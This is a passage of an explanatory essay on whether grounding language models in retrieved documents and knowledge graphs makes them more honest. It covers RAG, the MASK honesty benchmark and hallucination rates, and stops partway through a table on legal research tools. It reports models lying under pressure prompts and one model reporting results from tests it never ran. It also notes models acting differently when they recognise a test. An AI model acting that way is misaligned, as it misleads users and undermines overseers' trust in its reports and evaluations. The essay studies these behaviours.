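# Does grounding language models in structured knowledge make them more honest?

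## How outside knowledge reaches a language model

Grounding a large language model means giving it outside material when it answers a question and having it answer from that material. The material may be passages from documents, web search results, or entries from a store of structured knowledge, which holds facts in a fixed form that a program can query, such as a table or a knowledge graph. Developers use grounding mainly to reduce the false statements that language models often make in fluent, confident prose. Its advocates sometimes say it makes models more honest as well as more accurate. Those are separate claims, and testing either one requires knowing what a model can produce without outside material and how that material reaches the model.

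### What the weights hold

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's weights, or parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Nobody enters facts individually, yet the trained model completes many factual sentences correctly. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested this with gapped sentences such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the gap with the right word. On a set of ordinary questions, the right word was among the first ten candidates of BERT-large, a leading model of the day, 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a knowledge base that a specialised program had extracted from text. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters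 of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) reported that larger models did better when trained to answer questions without consulting any source. What a model can recall from its trained weights, without outside material, is called its parametric memory.

A language model can store only a limited amount of information in its parameters. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which a model can only memorise, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a billion parameters hold about 450 megabytes. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying this figure to today's much larger systems is an extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, would take about a trillion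 parameters and a hundred passes through the data.

For better-documented facts, storage space is no longer the main obstacle, and a wrong answer does not show that the fact is missing from the model's weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) profiled 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had encoded over 95% of them. The failures were in recall, especially for rare facts and for questions that reverse the order in which the training text presented the information. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that when a model's top answer is wrong, the right one may still be present as an improbable alternative. Further training on the model's own rare successes can make that answer more likely without adding any new fact.

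### Why a gap in memory still yields an answer

A database with no entry for someone's birthday returns nothing, whereas a language model always has some continuation available because it computes probabilities for the next token whatever the question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

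They also prove that some such errors follow from the statistics of training. Divide the plausible statements on a subject into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Draw statements half from error-free training text and half at random from E, and classify each as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If this procedure misclassifies a share m of the statements, then the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

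2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration that is small after ordinary training. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Birthdays also follow no pattern. If a date never appeared in the training text, the classifier does little better than a coin toss, m approaches one half, and the bound approaches 1. A companion result concerns facts that appear exactly once: if 20% of birthdays do, one should expect false output on at least 20% of them.

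These bounds apply to a model that has had only its first training on raw text. A model can still avoid false answers, since one that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Later training can teach a model to decline, although tests that score a blank no higher than a wrong answer reward guessing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how declining works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. A circuit that is active by default steers the model towards replying that it has too little information. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a feature for known entities, which suppresses the circuit, and the model answers. The unknown name "Michael Batkin" leaves the circuit on. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity feature, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur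 without interference when a name is familiar but the weights hold nothing else about the person. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so other mechanisms may well cause the same kind of error.

### Confabulation and hallucination

Such output is popularly called hallucination, which Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". In psychiatry the word means perceiving something that is not there. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, objected that a language model does not perceive anything, and proposed "confabulation" instead, the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented detail. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on confabulation in people, describes Henry, who has brain damage. He has been married for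 thirty years but says that he married four months ago. Asked how he already has four children, he says that they are adopted. He has no reliable memory to answer from and believes what he says, so he is not lying.

A confabulation is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact without intent to deceive. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the word similarly in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It treats "hallucination" as the colloquial equivalent and also counts output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements.

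*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines "confabulation" more narrowly, as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model named the right protein variant on some runs and a wrong one on others. A model that repeats a common misconception every time falls outside this definition, and de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, likewise call such a model misinformed. The narrow definition suits a detector that asks the same question repeatedly. The broad one is more useful for judging grounding, because outside material ought to correct a stable misconception as well as an arbitrary guess. Under either definition, the model resembles Henry only in its behaviour. De Boer and colleagues stress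 that the mechanisms differ, and Henry's sincerity has no obvious counterpart in a machine.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced what is now the standard way to ground a model in text. They joined a search system to a text generator and called the combination retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They wanted a memory that people could read, correct and replace without retraining.

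Their system began by splitting a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network, the document encoder, turned every passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar matters get similar lists. These vectors went into an index built for fast lookup. When a question x arrived, a second encoder turned it into a vector too, and the system fetched the passages z whose vectors had the largest inner product with it, typically the top five or ten. It then joined each passage to the question and passed the pair to the generator, a model called BART with 400 million parameters. The probability of an answer y was a weighted sum over the passages:

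p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

A passage that the search ranked highly counted for more in the answer. Later systems mostly drop this weighted sum. They put all the retrieved passages into one prompt and have a general-purpose model write the answer from them. They may also search by keyword instead of by vector, or run several searches in a row. They still split the text into passages, index them, search the index, add the results to the prompt and generate an answer, in that order.

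To test whether the index controlled the answers, Lewis and colleagues swapped it. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each. With the index from the matching year, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's index, the figures fell to 12% and 4%, which shows that for facts of this kind the answers followed the documents.

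RAG still uses parametric memory, however. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it. While generating text about Hemingway, it drew on a particular passage to begin the title of a novel, then finished the title with little dependence on any passage. BART without retrieval could complete the same title from its first two words. A RAG system's output therefore combines retrieved text with parametric memory, and the wording does not show which parts came from the documents.

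### Retrieval from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Each subject or object is a node and each relation is a labelled link, so triples that share a node form a network. Here is a small example with invented names.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Marrow | directs | Corran Observatory |
| Corran Observatory | located in | Hallin |
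| Hallin | part of | Vesmark |
| Ilse Marrow | born in | Kessby |

Vesmark is a country. Kessby is a town in the neighbouring country of Sundrey, but nobody has entered that fact, so the graph has no triple for it.

Suppose a user asks in which country Marrow works. The first step is entity linking, which matches names in the question to nodes. This is easy to get wrong in a large graph, where "Marrow" might also match a vegetable, a tissue and several other people. The system then collects triples around the linked node. In Pirrò (2026, *The Graph Language*), the search spreads outwards link by link, favours relations that resemble those in the question, and discards links below a relevance threshold. For this question, it would keep "directs", "located in" and "part of", which form a path from the person to the country.

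Alternatively, a program or the language model itself can translate the question into a formal query. In SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs of this type, the core of it looks like this:

```
SELECT ?country WHERE {
  :IlseMarrow :directs ?place .
  ?place :locatedIn ?town .
  ?town :partOf ?country .
}
```

The database finds values that satisfy all three lines at once and returns Vesmark. The last step converts the result into a form the language model can use. The simplest method is to write the triples as sentences ("Corran Observatory is located in Hallin") and add them to the prompt, as RAG does with passages. Pirrò argues that writing triples as sentences loses the graph's structure, and instead gives the model vectors computed from the graph. The question determines which form works better and whether either improves on plain text.

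Suppose the user asks in which country Marrow was born. The formal query gets as far as Kessby and returns an empty result, because the graph has no record of Kessby's country. A system that writes out nearby triples gives the model four true sentences, in which the only country is Vesmark. The model should decline to answer, but it could say "Vesmark", which is false but fits the question and comes from a trustworthy source. Pirrò's design is particularly exposed to this error because it answers by selecting an entity from the retrieved part of the graph, which doesn't include the correct answer, Sundrey.

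### Training, prompt, or check afterwards

Both procedures above supply structured knowledge through the model's input at answer time, but it can also enter earlier, during training. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) trained models directly on Wikidata triples. A model with 125 million parameters memorised one million triples with 95% accuracy. Another of the same size, trained on five million, reached 79%, so it held more facts in total but got about one answer in five wrong. Other projects from roughly 2019 to 2021 trained a text model and a representation of a graph together. Pirrò criticises one of these, JAKET, because jointly pre-training both parts is costly and complex.

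Retrieval largely displaced this line of work because facts are easier to correct in an index, as the index swap shows. Correcting an index means editing a record, while correcting a fact in the weights takes more training, which may damage other facts. Retrieval does require ongoing storage and extra text to process. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes training a separate memory module on what a model does with retrieved evidence, so that the model can later work without the search.

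Structured knowledge can also enter after the model has written its answer. A program breaks the answer into single claims, looks each one up in the graph, and corrects or flags those that conflict with it. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose compare this with retrieval before generation in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*. Checking avoids one weakness of retrieval, that a model may distort the facts while rewriting them. But both methods depend on the graph containing the relevant fact, and even large curated graphs such as Wikidata are incomplete. If a model answers that Marrow was born in Vesmark, no triple in the example supports or contradicts the claim, so a careful checker can only mark it as unverified.

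### Two senses of "grounding"

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "grounding" for a different problem, which is how words get their meaning. Stevan Harnad made the phrase "symbol grounding" standard in 1990. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary finds each unknown word defined by other unknown words, and never learns what any of them refers to. The usual proposal is that meaning needs some connection to perception or action.

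A single article can use "grounding" in both senses. De Boer and colleagues write that a model's output can be coherent "without being grounded in an experienced world model", and also that retrieval "strengthens grounding by linking outputs to external sources". A knowledge graph can provide those links, but not experience of the world. A fifth triple placing Kessby in Sundrey would give the model the evidence it needs to answer the question, but the model would still have only other words to connect "Sundrey" to.

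## What honesty means for a language model

A model that answers "Vesmark" when a user asks where Ilse Marrow was born has made a false statement. It may still have been honest, and it may still have kept to its source. Three standards apply to the same sentence, and each compares it with something different:

- Accuracy is agreement between the statement and the truth.
- Honesty is agreement between the statement and what the model believes, including how sure it is.
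- Faithfulness is agreement between the statement and the source in the model's prompt.

Developers often measure a model's accuracy and call it honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 Anthropic report that described its honesty tests as checking for "accurate and factual information". A model would count as more honest by that test whenever it learned more facts.

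### Four hard cases

Suppose a user asks which town Corran Observatory is in. The right answer is Hallin, but in the first two cases below, the system retrieves a document that wrongly places it in Kessby.

| What the model does | Accurate? | Honest? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "Kessby" and has no reason to doubt it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats "Kessby" as fact but believes "Hallin" | No | No | Yes |
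| Has no document, guesses "Hallin" and presents the guess as knowledge | Yes | No | No source to compare |
| Recalls "Hallin" but credits a gazetteer page in its prompt that it did not use | Yes on the town, no on the credit | No, unless it mistakes recall for reading | Yes if the page has "Hallin", otherwise no |

The two "Kessby" answers can be identical word for word and differ only in what the model believes, which the document may itself have changed. A model that doubts the document can stay honest by attributing the claim ("the document places it in Kessby") or by pointing out that the document conflicts with what it believes. A developer who tells a model to answer only from the supplied text, and in its own voice, is asking it to be faithful to the text even when that makes the answer dishonest.

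An ordinary quiz would give the lucky guess full marks, but stating it confidently leads the user to think the model knew the answer. The gazetteer answer makes two claims, one about the town and one about where the answer came from. A checker who compares only the town with the page will find no error, even if the claim about the source is false.

### How MASK measures honesty

Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. A tester can check a model's statement against the facts or a source, but has to infer what the model believes. Ren and colleagues do this in their MASK benchmark by questioning a model with and without pressure to deceive.

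MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). According to Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard page, the testers check whether a model has a belief about a yes-or-no proposition by asking it a neutral question three times, for instance whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the three answers agree, they ask two related questions once each. The model counts as having a belief only if all its answers are consistent.

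The testers also send the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to assert something false. The prompts fall into six types, with these shares in the private set of 500:

| Type | Share | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Provided facts | 27% | The prompt gives the model facts privately and encourages a false account to the user |
| Known facts | 20.6% | The model's role gives it a motive to misstate a widely documented fact |
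| Continuations | 20.6% | A draft contains falsehoods and the user wants more of it |
| Disinformation | 12.4% | The user requests misleading material |
| Doubling down | 11% | The model has already stated a falsehood and must now confirm or withdraw it |
| Fabricated statistics | 8.4% | The task tempts the model to invent or alter figures |

About half of the disinformation prompts contain an explicit request for the false position. In the other categories, only 15–25% do, and the rest rely on the incentive. For provided facts, the testers skip the neutral questions and assume the model believes what its prompt contains.

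Another language model then converts each response into a value for the proposition ("above 5%", "not above 5%"), and a program compares the values. If the pressured statement contradicts the belief, MASK counts the response as a lie. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. MASK also reports accuracy, the share of beliefs from the neutral questions that match the truth, so pressure does not affect it. On 150 examples labelled by hand, the automatic verdict matched the researchers' label 86.4% of the time.

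Among 30 models, Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of examples, DeepSeek-V3 on 53.5%, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. The honesty score is lenient because it counts evasive answers and cases without a stable belief as not lying. According to Scale Labs, these make up roughly 25–35% of responses. No model in the main comparison openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. However, the contributors wrote their prompts to make a set of existing models fail, so the lie rates do not apply to everyday use.

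The researchers built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately. They did ask GPT-4o about its earlier statement, using a follow-up question designed to take it out of its role. Its admissions and denials matched MASK's classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest.

MASK covers only part of honesty as defined above. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, it had no stable belief to contradict, so under MASK's rules it did not lie, even though it stated each date as fact. MASK also leaves out deception by omission.

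### Larger models were more accurate, not more honest

Ren and colleagues compared the accuracy and honesty scores of 27 models from five families with the compute used to train them. As compute increased, accuracy rose (rank correlation 0.87) and honesty fell (−0.60).

The scoring may account for part of that fall. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so they have more recorded beliefs to contradict. When a small model answers inconsistently, no belief is recorded and its answer cannot be counted as a lie. The safer conclusion is that scale alone does not produce honesty. Ren and colleagues attribute high scores more to design decisions and later training than to capability.

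Results from newer models support this. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview published in June 2026, covers seven more recent systems. Accuracy still rises with compute, and most of the seven are no more honest than the earlier downward trend predicts. Two are far more honest than it predicts and also rank at or near the top for accuracy, so a model can be both highly capable and highly honest. Honesty varies widely between developers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of about 45% for the coding model it assesses and 88.3% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

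Anthropic's recent models score higher still, though the scores have not risen steadily. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card, lists 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Mythos Preview. The score then fell with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's most capable model at that point. Its *System Card* (2026) reports a lower rate than for any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. When system prompts called for it, Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it identified the claims as false but went along with them, partly because they seemed "low-harm".

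Some people would call that acting. xAI, the developer of Grok, changed the grading so that obvious role-play does not count as lying. Under the new grading, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports dishonesty of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. Neither figure is comparable with Grok 2's 63.0%, so we cannot tell from them how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the grading. xAI's earlier *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) does state that training the model to be honest reduced its rate of lying. Whether role-play deceives users depends on what they know, so it does not mislead someone who asks for a conspiracy theorist's monologue but may mislead someone who cannot see the system prompt.

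A high MASK score does not mean that a model is bad at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran MASK on 12 models that process images and compared the results with their success as the impostor in a social deception game. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but still won about as often as the average impostor. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of transcripts from a behavioural audit, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a substantive choice. Those transcripts were not from MASK, and cheema complains that Anthropic has published little about in which direction, or how much, this awareness changes behaviour.

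### Whether a model has beliefs to report

If a language model has no beliefs, it can be right or wrong but not honest or dishonest. Murray Shanahan argued for something close to this in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Shanahan holds that a simple question-answering program built on a next-token predictor has no intention to communicate and does not "properly speaking" have beliefs. He also holds that it cannot take full part in human talk about truth, because it does not inhabit the world that people share.

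In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) later explained that he was objecting to how people use words, and that he had no metaphysical theory of what models are. He ties belief to behaviour, and thinks the word "belief" is closer to its ordinary use when it describes larger systems built around a model. On that view, evidence about a system's behaviour can count for or against saying that it has beliefs.

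Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who ascribe credences, or degrees of belief, to models generally mean it literally. They find it plausible but unproven that models have credences. Even if models do, the experimental techniques may not measure them accurately, in which case most published claims about a model's confidence would be false. The same worry applies to MASK, since an answer to a neutral question is still only a response to a prompt.

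Ren and colleagues use a working definition of belief as the answer a model gives when it is under no pressure to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks how to get to the French capital.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how consistent models' decisions are with the probabilities they state. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others about what to do. A model that puts a patient's risk at 40% should recommend a test if told to do so whenever the risk is above 33%. It should also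 take a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise.

Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number, z, could explain all the answers to a case. They treated z as the model's degree of belief and assumed that, for each yes-or-no decision,

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The formula makes "yes" more likely as z rises, and α and β fix where the decision tips and how sharply. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80–95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weak models were much less predictable and often changed their decision when the researchers reworded the same problem as a bet.

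This partly answers Keeling and Street. In the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers, so a direct question measures something that also guides decisions. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still refuse to call z a belief. But the sceptic would still have to explain what a model is doing when it contradicts an answer that otherwise predicts its behaviour well.

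The experiments also showed that a model's beliefs can shift within a conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and after each round of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half the variation in the answers depended on which round preceded them. MASK measures beliefs with neutral questions outside the pressured conversation, so it could in principle compare a statement with a belief the model no longer holds. Its repeated questions about settled facts reduce that risk. The problem is greater for grounding, because retrieved documents are meant to change what the model believes. A fair test has to compare a grounded answer with the model's belief after reading the documents.

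### The case for grounding in six premises

The argument that grounding makes a language model more honest needs all of the following:

1. False statements come mostly from missing facts.
2. Grounding supplies those facts.
3. The model weighs them properly against its own memory.
4. It abstains when they do not suffice for an answer.
5. Its stated confidence tracks how often it is right.
6. It reports truthfully where its answer came from.

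Premises 1 to 3 would make answers more accurate, but a model could satisfy them and still bluff whenever a search returned nothing useful. Premise 4 rules out answering "Vesmark" when the graph has no country for Kessby. Premise 5 deals with the lucky guess, and premise 6 with the unused gazetteer. Each premise can be partly true. For example, if missing facts cause half of a model's false statements, supplying every missing fact would remove at most about half of them.

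### Do false statements come mostly from missing facts?

Premise 1 has good support for plain factual questions. Kalai and colleagues showed why a model trained on raw text will tend to invent birthdays that it has rarely or never seen. Even highly capable models make the same general kind of error on MASK's neutral questions, though they tend to score over 70%. Those questions involve no pressure to deceive, and outside facts might correct many of the errors.

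In MASK, a response counts as a lie only if the model gave a different answer to the neutral questions or had the relevant facts in its prompt. In the 44.5% of examples where GPT-4o contradicted itself, it already had another answer available, so retrieving a document with that same answer would give it no new information.

The "provided facts" examples, which make up 274 of the 1,000 public examples, come closest to grounding because the prompt contains the relevant facts. Ren and colleagues found that no category accounted for a disproportionate share of lies, so having the facts in the prompt gave no obvious protection. These prompts also encourage the model to mislead the user, which an ordinary search system does not do. But they show that a model can have the right information in its prompt and still assert the opposite.

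Conversely, researchers have made models more honest without giving them any facts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways to shift a model's internal activity, as it writes, towards patterns associated with honesty. These methods raised the MASK score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, with the largest gains on known and provided facts. Ren and colleagues got a smaller improvement, 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B, by adding an instruction to be honest and truthful. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72% normally and 82% when it reasons at length before answering, without consulting an outside source in either mode.

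A model can be dishonest without being pressured. An early version of Mythos 5.1 reported results from tests it had never run, and Anthropic's readings of its internal activity suggested that it represented those results as invented. Another model produced the readings by translating the activity into words, so they are suggestive evidence at best.

MASK cannot settle whether missing facts cause *most* false statements, because its prompts are far more adversarial than everyday questions. Premise 1 is therefore plausible when a user asks a factual question and nothing in the prompt favours a false answer, but it fails when something does. Suppose a shop's assistant has a phone's true battery life in its prompt, along with an instruction to close the sale. If it tells a customer that the battery lasts twice as long, a search would not have prevented the false statement, because the assistant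 already had the correct figure.

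## Whether retrieved text reduces false answers

Premise 2 is that grounding supplies the facts a model lacks. Developers test this for documents and web search by asking a model the same questions with search on and off. They often compare accuracy, the share of all questions the model gets right. Accuracy can rise even when users receive more false answers.

### Counting abstentions separately

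Suppose a model faces 100 questions, first without search and then with it.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 20 | 10 | 70 | 20% | 67% |
| With search | 70 | 25 | 5 | 70% | 74% |

Precision is the share of attempted answers that are right. Accuracy and precision are both higher with search, but the user gets 25 false answers instead of 10. This can happen because accuracy does not distinguish errors from abstentions, and precision does not reflect how many questions the model attempts.

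Whether the extra right answers justify the extra wrong ones depends on how harmful an error is. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. The model then scores 20 − 10c without search and 70 − 25c with it, so search is better only if c is below 50/15, or about 3.3. Someone looking up a trivia answer would use search, but someone checking a drug dose might prefer the model that usually abstains, and look the dose up elsewhere.

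Real models differ just as widely in how often they abstain. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. It was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many false answers. Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

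### Short questions with one right answer

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, got 55% of SimpleQA questions right and 40% wrong without web access, leaving about 5% for abstentions. With web search, it gets 95.1% right, according to Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) in *HalluHard*, so at most 4.9% of its answers are wrong. The older GPT-4o got 52% wrong without web access, while a search version of it got 90% right and therefore at most 10% wrong. On these questions, search both raised accuracy and removed most of the false answers. Fan and colleagues think the test has little room left to measure further improvement, since roughly 3% of its questions are faulty.

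Search also seems to narrow the gap between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports scores from Google's FACTS benchmark, which tests memory and search separately. From memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. With search, they scored 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%, so the spread shrank from 46 points to 11. However, the two parts use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores does not measure the effect of search. The scores also count only right answers, so Opus 4.5's low score from memory could come from errors, abstentions or both.

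### Biographies and explanations

In a long answer, a model can abstain on any claim by leaving it out. OpenAI measured the share of false claims in answers to prompts from two public test sets. LongFact asks for detailed accounts of concepts or of particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. One copy of OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims in each answer, and another checked them on the web. OpenAI charted the results in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

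| Model | Browsing | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

Browsing removed about three quarters of the errors in biographies for both models, but only about a quarter to a third of those in answers about concepts. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of why models invent facts. Many texts explain a well-known concept, whereas a date in someone's career may appear in the training text once or not at all.

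The choice of model mattered more than browsing did. GPT-5 made fewer errors without browsing than o3 did with it, on all three sets of prompts. The gap persists on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, where OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows a false-claim rate of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for o3. gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7, so GPT-5's lower error rate did not come simply from saying much less.

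OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that with browsing on, a later model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, made false claims less than 1% of the time in each of five fields, including law and finance. AIGazine, relaying OpenAI's figures, reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were false and 5.8% of its responses had a major error. Even low error rates add up over a response. If each of seven claims has a 0.8% chance of being false, the response has about a 5.5% chance of containing at least one false claim.

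Press reports also allow a rough comparison of error rates with and without browsing. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post about the launch, cites error rates of 16.8%, 12.7% and 10.9% for the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and adds that the last figure drops with browsing. AIGazine reports that 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% of responses had a major error, apparently with browsing on. If both sets use the same measure, browsing roughly halved the rate for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 without browsing but worse with it, which would mean that using browsing well is partly a separate skill from answering accurately without it.

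OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors than for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a factuality test that uses conversations in which users had flagged an error. The test does not separate the effect of browsing, so it does not update this comparison.

### Harder conversations with citations

Fan and colleagues built the HalluHard benchmark because search had made older tests too easy. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims, and an automatic judge looks up the cited sources, including PDFs. The judge counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist as described or does not support the claim. For programming questions, it assesses each response as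 a whole and flags it if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

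Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by about 30% for GPT-5.2. Both models improved most on research and medicine, where an answer depends on details in particular documents. The rate rose by two or three points for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and for Opus 4.5 on code, but each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so these rises could be due to chance.

The benchmark counts a true claim as a hallucination if its citation fails to support it, so these percentages measure faithfulness to the cited source at least as much as accuracy. The benchmark also disadvantages models without search, which have to cite from memory. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* describes work on literature reviews in which GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access.

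On the research questions, search reduced errors in references by a larger proportion than errors in what the models said about them. With search, GPT-5.2's rate of bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while its rate of unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. Opus 4.5's rates fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for references and from 83.9% to 29.5% for content. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic sources. They think this probably explains the difference in unsupported content, so some of Opus 4.5's advantage may come from choosing sources it could read.

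With browsing, under 1% of GPT-5.2's claims on legal prompts were false in OpenAI's tests, whereas HalluHard reports 35.6% on legal questions. Both figures can be right because OpenAI used prompts like those people type into ChatGPT and looked for factual errors, while HalluHard uses harder questions and also penalises bad citations. The automatic graders can make mistakes too. People agreed with OpenAI's grader on 75% of claims in the GPT-5 tests. HalluHard's judge agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of its decisions about content, in a check of just over 120 claims.

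### Legal research tools

Lawyers had reason to care about these error rates before most other users did, because courts had punished some lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. Vendors offered retrieval as the solution. In 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that RAG cut hallucinations in its research tool "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that promise on three commercial products between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 queries and registered them publicly in advance, so that they could not pick queries to suit the result. There were 80 general research questions, 70 questions about a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 questions about simple facts of cases, and 22 questions that contained a false premise. The researchers graded every response by hand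 and counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. They classed refusals, replies that missed the question, and correct replies without a citation as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

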